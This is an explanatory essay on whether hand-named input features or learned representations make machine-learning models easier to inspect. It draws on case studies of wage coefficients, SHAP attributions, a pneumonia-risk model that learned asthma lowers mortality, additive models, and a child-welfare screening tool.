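# Interpretable input features and learned representations: which makes it easier to see what a model has learned

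## Input features, learned representations and what it means to inspect a model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. It takes in numbers that describe a case and returns a prediction. Someone has to choose those numbers. They can be quantities that people already know, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, or coordinates that another procedure has computed from the data. The choice affects both how well the model predicts and how much a person can learn by inspecting it. Some companies choose models partly because they are easier to inspect. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring firm, cites interpretability as a motive for using logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on inputs such as debt ratio and the number of late payments.

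An *input feature* is a quantity that the model receives for each case, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. A *learned representation* is a set of coordinates that is computed from data and that a model works in. Nobody fixes the meaning of those coordinates in advance. Examples are principal components (weighted sums of the input features that capture as much of the variation as possible), the feature spaces behind kernels (functions that score how similar two cases are), and the activations of a neural network (the numbers it computes between input and output). A *learned relation* is how the model's output changes with its inputs.

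Learned representations became popular because choosing features by hand is slow. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described feature engineering as a way to use human ingenuity to make up for learning algorithms' inability to extract useful information from raw data. They wanted algorithms to learn coordinates that were useful for prediction and, they hoped, aligned with the separate factors that produced the data, whether or not anyone could name those coordinates.

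An *interpretable feature* is one whose meaning the intended reader knows and can reason about, so whether a feature is interpretable depends on the reader. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase or an equivalent and found that only 30 defined it even briefly. Seven of those 30 took it to mean features that people had selected or engineered (or ones resembling them), and four defined it by contrast with the features of neural networks or principal components. The paper splits the idea into several properties. A feature is "readable" if its label uses words the reader knows, "understandable" if it refers to something in the world the reader can reason about, and "meaningful" if the reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome. In a model that predicts a car's top speed, horsepower has all three properties.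 Normalized horsepower is readable but hard to reason about, the car's color is understandable but has no obvious relation to speed, and an engineered feature labelled "x12" may predict well but have none of the three.

### One linear model, read closely

The easiest learned relation to read is that of a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. A tutorial for users of a Python software library, scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, fits one to a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of a worker's hourly wage:

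$$\log_{10}(\text{wage}) = 0.0547 \cdot \text{education} - 0.0309 \cdot \text{age} + 0.0350 \cdot \text{experience} + \dots$$

Education, age and experience are in years, and the dots stand for a constant and sixteen more weights, on things like occupation, sex and union membership. Adding 0.0547 to the logarithm multiplies the wage by about 1.13, so the weight on education means 13% more pay per year of schooling. (The tutorial's own commentary gives the weights in dollars per hour, which would be right only if the model predicted the wage itself.)

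The weight on age is more puzzling. It lowers predicted pay by about 7% for each year of age, yet a plot of wages against age alone slopes upward. Both are correct, because a weight describes how the prediction changes when one feature changes and *all the others stay fixed*. The weight on age therefore compares two workers with the same schooling and experience, one of them a year older.

Such pairs barely exist in this survey. In every row that the tutorial prints, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages of the three columns fit the same formula to within a hundredth of a year. So a worker who gets a year older normally gains a year of experience, and the two weights together give 0.0350 − 0.0309 = 0.0041, or about 1% more pay. Someone who stayed in school a year longer than a colleague of the same age has a year less experience, which reduces the 13%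 to about 5%. Although the 13% is exact for the fitted function, it is a poor description of how any two workers in the data differ.

Because the three features are so closely related, many different sets of weights give almost the same predictions. The tutorial refits the model 25 times, each time leaving out a fifth of the workers. In some fits the weight on experience is positive and the weight on age is negative, and in others the signs are reversed. Removing age from the inputs makes the weight on experience vary much less.

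The size of a weight also depends on its feature's units. Union membership has the largest raw weight, but it ranges only from 0 to 1, while age spans decades. When each weight is multiplied by its feature's typical spread, age, experience and education have the most influence on the prediction.

### Attributions

Nobody can read a model with hundreds of decision trees or millions of weights in this way. The usual substitute is an *attribution*, a number computed after training for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess when one knows nothing about the case, and then reveals the features of the case one at a time, recording how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can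 depend on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S^R \cup i) - v(S^R) \right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over the orders in which features can be revealed, $S^R$ is the set of features revealed before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The attributions add up to this prediction minus the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. A worker with 16 years of schooling, against an average of 13, would get 0.0547 × 3 ≈ 0.16 for education, which multiplies the predicted wage by about 1.46.

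The phrase "expected output when only some features are known" is ambiguous, because one can fill in the unknown features either with values that usually accompany the known ones or independently of them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey records from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which the model did not use, received credit for the predictions only when they kept the correlations between features. They think the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, and in the paper's loan data, ignoring correlations gave better guidance on lowering the predicted risk. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model,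 and keeping correlations recovered more of the true genes in a simulation where Chen and colleagues had chosen those genes themselves.

Attributions also depend on how a feature is coded. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with the median age of one of twelve ranges. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the predicted class stayed the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, checked that such shifts are larger than SHAP's random variation from run to run. Across six ways of grouping ages, between 45% and 94% of the 120 people tested got a markedly different attribution for age with no change in predicted class. The ranking of features hardly moved, though, so Hwang and colleagues' example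 looks more dramatic than Patel's typical case. Patel also points out that grouping ages changes the frozen model's input, so some of the shift correctly reflects that slightly different input. A reader who sees "age" on a chart of attributions can't tell which coding produced the number.

### The safety argument for readable models

Safety engineering offers one reason to read the model itself, even though attributions are available for any model. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the uncertainty about harms whose probabilities are unknown. Standard training deals only with the risk, and it assumes that future cases will resemble the training data. When engineers can't estimate the probability of a hazard, they can design the system without it. For example, an airship without hydrogen needs no device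 to stop hydrogen from igniting. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this inherently safe design.

A machine-learning model can learn a pattern that holds in the training data but will fail, or do damage, in use. A complex model may use such a pattern and score well. If people can read the model, they can notice features that capture a quirk of the data and exclude them before anyone relies on the predictions. Explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't give the same assurance, because "the interpretation is not the decision rule that is actually used".

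Varshney and Alemzadeh's best illustration is a project at IBM to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on a model of readable if-then rules. A few of the predictive features reflected contracts that obliged staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. That pattern was real in the records but would not continue. A test on held-out records from the same years would probably not have revealed this, since those records would contain the same contracts. This is a single case, told by people who worked on it, and they don't compare it with what an attribution method would have shown.

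Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a simpler model used to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the original everywhere, it could replace the original. It may also rely on different features. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and leave out race. Since race is correlated with both in the data, an explanatory model could imitate the predictions well with a rule about race, giving a judge a false account of the original model. This objection is strongest against explanations that are themselves substitute models. SHAP's attributions sum to the model's actual prediction, but they are a few numbers about one case and don't determine what the model would output for the next one.

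The safety argument also has weaknesses. It depends on a reader recognizing the quirk, and deleting a feature may not remove the information it carries. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for approving solar-panel loans in rural India. Using the applicant's surname, a strong indicator of religion and caste, improved the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made its decisions less fair. They note that dropping the surname doesn't guarantee fairness, because other features may be correlated with it.

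Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that readable models may lose some accuracy on standard tests. Rudin thinks the loss is often negligible for tabular data with meaningful features, and reports that algorithms for predicting electrical-grid failures in New York differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains, and argues only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing those gains.

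### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguished three things that "a model people can read" might mean. *Simulatability* means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each part of the model, including each input and each weight, has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these distinctions, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

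A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. A person with a calculator could simulate the wage model, with its nineteen weights, in a few minutes, but nobody could simulate a linear model with fifty thousand weights, even though it has the same mathematical form. Algorithmic transparency doesn't guarantee stable weights. The wage model has exactly one best set of weights for any given sample, yet those weights swap signs when the sample changes a little. Lipton gives a similar warning about decomposability. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

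Decomposability requires inputs that are themselves interpretable, so Lipton argues that a linear model may be less interpretable than a neural network in this respect, contrary to the usual ranking. To match the network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, and then nobody can say what its weights apply to. The network can use raw or lightly processed data, whose features at least have a plain meaning. In Lipton's work on clinical time series, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks only by giving up decomposability. But this comparison covers only the inputs. The network also has layers of unnamed activations between its inputs and output, which a linear model lacks.

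### Four questions to put to a model

Someone who inspects a model may want to know any of four things, and an answer to one of them doesn't settle the rest.

In the wage model, the survey's documentation defines what the education coordinate means. A learned coordinate has no such definition, so somebody has to work out its meaning afterwards, for instance by looking at which inputs have the largest weights in a principal component, or which texts activate a sparse feature. Sparse features are produced by a small auxiliary network that rewrites a larger network's activations as many features, most of which are inactive for any given input.

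Weights show how the output of a whole linear model depends on each coordinate, while attributions show something narrower, for one prediction. You can read either without knowing what the coordinate means. A weight of 0.3 on "x12" is as exact as a weight of 0.3 on horsepower.

The wage model's 13% for a year of schooling describes the model and may not be the real effect of schooling on wages. According to the scikit-learn tutorial, capable people may stay in school longer, so education may partly stand in for aptitude, which the survey did not measure. A government that used the weight to predict the effect of subsidizing degrees could overestimate the benefit.

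Whether a person can use the answer depends on who they are and what they have to do. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs translated into familiar terms, reasons to the same result. Interpretability is a matter of degree, since the user and the function may agree on some inputs and differ on others. Checking every input is infeasible even for small problems (a hundred black-or-white pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ different images), so researchers test samples.

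Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, rank such tests by how close they come to real use. In the most demanding tests, experts do their actual job, such as diagnosing patients. In less demanding ones, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. The least demanding tests involve no people and use a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features, which makes sense only if someone has already shown that the proxy tracks what people understand. Such evidence is scarce for features. Of the 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, one had measured the interpretability of features in a user study.

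## Pneumonia risk: a dangerous rule found because the inputs had names

The best-known argument for building models on named inputs comes from a 1990s study of pneumonia. Most people survive pneumonia, and treating mild cases at home is cheaper and more comfortable than treating them in hospital. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted a model that used early findings to estimate a patient's risk of death, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home.

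Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from 78 American hospitals and tested them on 4,352 others. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 features, including age, asthma, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. One model was a neural network with about 600 weights. Another was a set of if-then rules, learned by a program that Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule classed patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Anyone could read a single rule, but the rule-based models had 204 rules on average.

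The best-known rule, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying, appears in neither paper. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program learned this rule too. Doctors would expect the opposite. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have fixed that, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. Perhaps it had also learned that pregnant women were at low risk. So they gave up the network, their most accurate model, and used logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

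This account was published some twenty years later and comes from a participant, since Caruana is an author of both the 1997 and 2015 papers. The pattern itself is well supported. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death, after adjusting for the other features.

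### Why asthma patients died less often

According to Caruana and colleagues, asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

A made-up example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose asthma raises the risk of death from 11% to 16% under ordinary care, and intensive care halves that to 8%. A model trained on hospital records will correctly predict 8% for patients with asthma. But a doctor who sees 8% and sends the patient home takes away the treatment that made the risk so low. This is *confounding*, because treatment is related to both asthma and survival but is missing from the features.

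Testing the model on more hospital records can't reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. Cooper and colleagues knew their data had this general weakness, and said they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could have tested this assumption by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but considered that unethical. The asthma rule revealed a specific group of patients for whom the assumption fails.

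### The additive model

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so it can't represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. The 2015 paper uses a *generalized additive model*, which replaces each weight with a curve, and then adds terms for a few pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each *shape function* $f_j$ gives the amount that each value of feature $j$ adds to the score, and $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding one point to the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

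The curves come from many small decision trees. Training begins with every curve flat. The algorithm takes one feature, grows a small tree that uses only that feature to predict the model's remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through them all until accuracy on separate patients stops improving. Caruana and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The error bars on each curve show the variation between resamples.

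The algorithm adds pairs of inputs last. It ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors, then uses cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data) to choose how many to keep. Here it kept ten, so the final model had 56 terms. One of the pairs combines age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

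A reader can plot every term, as a curve for a single feature or a heat map for a pair. As *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) notes, these curves describe exactly how an additive model computes its prediction, although the heat maps are harder to read. This is an advantage over attributions, but a smaller one when there are three or more possible outcomes. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) shows that an outcome can become more likely even where its own curve is falling, because its probability also depends on the other outcomes' curves.

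Caruana and colleagues also found that the additive models were the most accurate of those they compared on the pneumonia data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They ran the same comparison for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

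| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the one from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on these patients, which would put it roughly level with the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from its finer curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided continuous features into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

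### One patient's score

As an example, an 86-year-old has asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C, and every other term is at its average of zero. The constant is the log-odds of the overall death rate, 10.86%. The paper gives +0.35 for age 86 and at least +1 for such a fever. It shows the asthma term only as a graph, so the calculation below uses about −0.22, which corresponds to the 20% reduction in odds that Lengerich and colleagues report.

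| Term | Adds to score | Score so far | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.11 | −2.11 | 11% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.76 | 15% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.76 | 32% |
| Asthma | −0.22 | −0.98 | 27% |

A doctor can edit the model by setting the asthma term to zero, which puts this patient back at 32%. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the score. An expert would have to judge how much to raise it, because the records contain no asthma patients who were treated at home.

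### What the names did and did not provide

If the asthma column had been labelled "x12", nobody would have objected to its term, because they couldn't have compared it with what they knew about asthma. Feature names helped again in 2015, when Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The team in the 1990s had not recognized either problem. In my view this is better evidence for readable models than the asthma story, because the readers found something they weren't already looking for.

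But finding the cause required knowing that asthma patients go to intensive care, which the names could not reveal because none of the 46 features records treatment. A surprising term can also have other explanations, such as a coding error or a feature that only cancels noise in another one. For chest pain and lung disease, Caruana and colleagues only suspect earlier or more aggressive treatment, and they want further investigation before anyone edits those terms.

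A reader checking this way also catches only the rules that contradict their expectations. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The paper suggests that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might reflect different treatment of the very old or be an artifact. These explanations sound plausible, but the curve can't show whether they are right.

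A feature's name can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the data were coded. For example, 91% of the patients have a "heart rate" of zero because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the model's curve still covers that range. Caruana and colleagues discovered the problem because the curve had an odd shape.

Size is another limit. The readmission model has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and the paper examines it through the six largest terms for each of three patients. This may explain those three predictions well, but it is a poor way to search for another rule like the asthma one, because a term that matters only to a small group of patients could rank low in overall importance.

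Removing a bad term is also harder than it looks. One of the 46 features is the number of diseases a patient has, and Cooper and colleagues list the ten diseases it counts. Asthma is one of them. Someone who deletes the asthma column and retrains the model therefore leaves the information in place, because a patient has asthma exactly when the count exceeds the sum of the other nine columns. An additive model could rebuild the old effect without error:

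$$-0.22 \cdot \text{asthma} = -0.22 \cdot \text{number of diseases} + 0.22 \cdot (\text{sum of the other nine})$$

The reader would then see no asthma term, only slightly different terms for ten other features. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids this because it leaves the other curves unchanged. But those curves may already include some of the asthma effect, because training spreads an effect across correlated features.

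### Equally accurate models with different curves

How an additive model (GAM) divides credit among its inputs depends on the training algorithm. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for fitting these models on ten datasets. Four had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the curves they fitted to the same input could differ a lot.

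The COMPAS dataset records whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. A greedy version of the tree-based algorithm, which always picks the most useful feature next, showed almost no effect of race. An algorithm that fits smooth splines showed a strong one. The regular tree-based algorithm, which gives every feature a turn, also showed a much larger effect than the greedy version, although their losses differed by less than 0.5%. Chang and colleagues think the greedy version had moved the effect of race into correlated features. Someone auditing the greedy model for racial bias would see a flat curve for race and might wrongly conclude that the model had no such bias.

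Tree-based curves can also show errors in the data that splines do not. In the MIMIC-II intensive-care records, the tree-based curve for a measure of lung function has a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. Doctors rarely measure this quantity in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The spline could not bend sharply enough to show the drop and was distorted over a wide range around 332.

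However, trees make the opposite mistake. When Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, so that they knew the true curves, the tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump in the risk from blood pressure where the true curve was smooth. Each algorithm did best on outcomes generated by a model of its own kind.

They ran the same kind of simulation with the pneumonia features, scoring each algorithm from 0 (furthest from the true curves) to 100 (closest) and keeping its worst score across five ways of generating outcomes. The regular tree-based algorithm got 40 and the spline got 4, although their AUCs on the real pneumonia outcomes had been 85.3% and 85.2%. So accuracy barely helps decide which of two curves to believe. Fitting several kinds of additive model and trusting only what they agree on would be safer, although correlated features could still mislead all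 of them. The asthma effect does well by this standard, since Lengerich and colleagues report that it doesn't depend on the type of model.

### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues looked for signs of confounding by treatment. If doctors start a treatment when a measurement passes a threshold, patients just beyond it may do better than patients just short of it, and the risk curve will drop there. In the pneumonia data, patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL (a sign of advanced kidney trouble) had a lower risk than those with more moderate levels. Risk also jumped where systolic blood pressure fell below 80.

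The pneumonia records don't show which treatments each patient received, but a later set of intensive-care records, MIMIC-IV, does. In those records, the risk of death falls once blood sodium passes 150 mEq/L, and patients above that level receive more water and electrolytes. The use of continuous dialysis rises sharply when creatinine reaches 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL, and the risk of death declines at very high creatinine levels. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients below such thresholds may not be getting treatment that would help them.

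This is stronger evidence than the explanations for the age curve, because the treatment data might not have matched. It is still observational, and the paper says that proving a causal link would take prospective studies. The models are also tree-based, so some of the jumps could be spurious, like those Chang and colleagues produced in simulation. Lengerich and colleagues try to guard against this with error bars from resampling and a test that compares each jump with a straight line.

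### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. For many problems, many different models predict about equally well, and a large set of such models probably includes at least one that people can read. The pneumonia results fit this argument. The results of Chang and colleagues fit it too, but they also show that the set may contain several readable models that disagree, so an analyst who finds one of them can't be sure its curves are right, even though it predicts accurately.

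The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies from one problem to another. In that comparison, the best additive models and boosted trees that could combine features both averaged an AUC of 86.6% over the ten datasets. On MIMIC-II, however, a random forest reached 86.0% and the best additive model 83.5%. Choosing logistic regression over a neural network, as was done in the 1990s, also seems to lose more accuracy on a second pneumonia dataset, where Caruana and colleagues report AUCs of 0.77 and 0.86 respectively. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) argue in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* that it is important to seek the highest possible predictive performance.

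Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, says that the accuracy of machine learning comes at a cost in understanding, but also describes a way to measure what a simpler model gives up. A model's *completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that it delivers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{model}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

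In several experiments on choices between gambles, simple economic models were nearly complete. If we treat 1 minus AUC as the error and the random forest as the best possible model, the additive model on MIMIC-II is about 93% complete (0.335 divided by 0.36).

Additive models face stronger competition in recent benchmarks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 tabular datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. Neural networks pretrained on many other tables did best on small datasets, and other neural networks, with enough tuning and averaging, matched or beat boosted trees. The 16 models included the Explainable Boosting Machine, a descendant of the 2015 pneumonia model, but none of the leaders the paper singles out is an additive model. The leaders also keep changing. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a successor to one of the pretrained networks in the benchmark,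 came out five months later.

So Rudin's claim looks too strong if it means that the readable model will usually rank first. It may well hold if it means that the readable model will perform almost as well as the best one, which is what matters to a hospital. Elo counts how often a model wins and ignores the margin, so a model that trailed by 0.001 on every dataset would have a very low Elo score but be almost as useful.

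All of these comparisons also score a model on how well it predicts what happened under the care patients actually received, which was the wrong target for the pneumonia team's purpose. Setting the asthma term to zero would probably lower the model's AUC on the test patients, because those with asthma did die less often, but it would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home.

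## Child welfare screening: readable features that still confused their users

Many people who use a model have neither the time to study it nor the power to change it, unlike the researchers who found the asthma rule. In the United States, when a teacher or neighbor reports possible child abuse, screeners at a local agency decide whether to investigate. Missing a case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can harm a family. In 2018, agencies investigated 56% of reports and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those cases.

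Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, describe a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model for this job. The model predicts how likely it is that the child will be removed from home within two years, and converts the result into a score from 1 to 20. It is a lasso regression, a linear model with a penalty on the size of its weights. In the standard form, training looks for the weights that minimize

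$$\sum_{n}\Big(y_n - w_0 - \sum_j w_j x_{nj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $y_n$ is the outcome of past case $n$, $x_{nj}$ is the value of feature $j$ in that case, $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $w_0$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. The county's model had 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, past referrals to the agency and past court involvement. Many had a weight at or near zero.

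The model is readable by the usual standards, because it is linear and people made all its features by hand, but the score alone was of little use to the screeners. Three teams each reviewed seven to nine past cases, spending five to ten minutes on each case, and tended to ignore the score when they disagreed with it. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

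### Showing the screeners why

Zytek and colleagues then built a tool, also called Sibyl, that lists each feature's SHAP contribution to the score. Red bars mark features that raise the child's risk, and blue bars mark those that lower it. Other pages let a screener change feature values and see how the score changes, compare the case with past cases that got the same score, or see which features matter most overall.

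The researchers tested the tool with 13 screeners and with 12 data scientists and social scientists who had no screening experience. Participants read seven reports of possible abuse, decided whether to investigate each one, and answered questions about the tool. The screeners called the page of contributions helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, and called each of the other pages helpful in at most 20.5%. Nobody in either group listed the ranking of overall importance as helpful.

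These figures show what people liked, but Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the tool improved anyone's decisions. They had no outcomes to check against because, for privacy, they combined real written reports with computer-generated feature values. Combining them may have caused some of the confusion, since one participant mentioned discrepancies between the report and the tool.

People's reasons for trusting a prediction are not very reassuring either. The most common, given in 10 of 41 answers, was that the score matched the screener's own intuition. People without screening experience said the model influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One person without screening experience had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely.

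### What confused them

Most of the confusion came from the features. Some were badly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The wording comes from *one-hot encoding*, which replaces a category with a separate yes-or-no feature for each possible value, because a linear model only takes numbers as input. A screener has to translate each of these features back into a statement about the child.

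One-hot encoding can also make the contributions look strange. The model used the child's age in years as well as yes-or-no features for age groups, and an age group could contribute a lot while age itself contributed nothing. As in the wage example, a contribution here is the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Suppose that "under 1" has a weight of 0.4 and covers 10% of children, that "between 1 and 3" has a weight of 0.2 and covers 25%, and that all other age features have a weight of zero. For a baby, the tool would show:

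| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Child is under 1 | TRUE | 0.4 × (1 − 0.10) = +0.36 |
| Child is between 1 and 3 | FALSE | 0.2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.05 |
| Age in years | 0 | 0 |

The second row means only that the baby isn't in another high-risk group, but it looks like a reason to worry less about the baby. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by adding up the contributions of related features, so that the screener would see a single line, "age: under 1", with +0.31.

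Clearer wording could not fix every feature. One participant saw that two missing parental birth dates had a large blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective". The feature's name is plain, but it doesn't explain why missing dates should lower a child's risk. Perhaps agencies hold fewer details on families they have rarely dealt with, and those families really are at lower risk. Or missing dates may make it harder to match a child to a later record of removal, in which case the pattern is an error in the data.

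The feature's name let someone notice a surprising relation, as it did for asthma. But Zytek and colleagues saw no attempts by users to correct the model's logic. Screeners had only minutes per case, analyzed every case themselves, and tended to disregard the model when they thought it was wrong. They also showed almost no interest in how the model worked and wanted to know about the particular child instead.

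Zytek and colleagues conclude that for people like these screeners, interpretable features may matter more than an interpretable model. The study clearly shows that a linear model with hand-made features can confuse people, which supports the claim that interpretable features matter. It gives weaker support for the claim that they matter more than an interpretable model, because the screeners saw feature contributions but never the model's equation, and nobody tested a more complex model with the same features.

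### Seven properties of one feature

In their 2022 paper on interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues drew on this project and four others to list useful properties of features. Besides being readable, understandable and meaningful, a feature can be worded the way its users speak, express a broader concept, or be traceable to its source. The table illustrates these properties with made-up examples about a family's past referrals.

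| Property | What it requires | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words the user knows | "Past referrals" | "ref_ct" |
| Human-worded | The user's natural phrasing | "The family has past referrals" | "Has no past referrals: FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the user can reason about | Number of referrals | Logarithm of that number |
| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | Number of referrals | Weekday of the last referral |
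| Abstract concept | A broader idea, computed from several features | "Involvement with the agency", from referrals, investigations and court cases | Number of referrals |
| Trackable | A link to the raw data | A count that opens the list of referrals | A count with no source |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recompute the value | "Referrals in the past five years, including those not investigated" | "Recent referrals" |

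The list distinguishes between problems that the word "uninterpretable" covers. "Role of child is sibling is FALSE" is readable but not human-worded, so rewording it helps. The missing birth dates are understandable but not meaningful, so the remedy is to investigate the feature or drop it.

Researchers have mostly ignored these distinctions. Of the 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, 47 mentioned interpretable features without elaborating. In the only reviewed study that measured interpretability with users, 35 people received the formula for each feature and were asked to calculate its value on new data. This tests whether a feature is simulatable, but a person could pass without knowing why the feature matters.

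### Turning model-ready data back

Data scientists usually transform features before training, to suit the model. Zytek and colleagues argue that they should also reverse these transformations before showing the features to anyone. Some reversals lose nothing. For example, standardizing a feature means subtracting its average $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which turns an elevation of 3,179 meters into 0.784 in the paper's forestry example. A weight $w$ on the standardized value is the same as a weight of $w/\sigma$ per meter, so data scientists can show the elevation in meters and still describe the model exactly. Merging one-hot features back into a category keeps their total contribution, as in the example of the baby.

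Other changes make a feature easier to read but hide part of what the model does. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse, because screeners had too many numbers to look at. If the model gave each physical-abuse referral a weight of 0.3 and each emotional-abuse referral a weight of 0.1, two physical-abuse referrals would contribute 0.6 and two emotional-abuse referrals would contribute 0.2, but the screen would show "2 referrals" in both cases. They warn that someone could exploit this. If a model that predicts reoffending uses race, a developer could hide the effect of race by folding it into a feature called "socioeconomic factors".

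A familiar feature name can also mislead when the feature's value has an unfamiliar meaning. Hospitals record diagnoses with standard codes, and the American system has about 70,000 of them. A model can use broad clinical groups, which are readable but lose detail, or learned vectors, which keep more detail but have no readable dimensions. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) combine the two by creating one feature for each clinical group and computing its value from the learned vectors. They report that these features predict about as well as the vectors.

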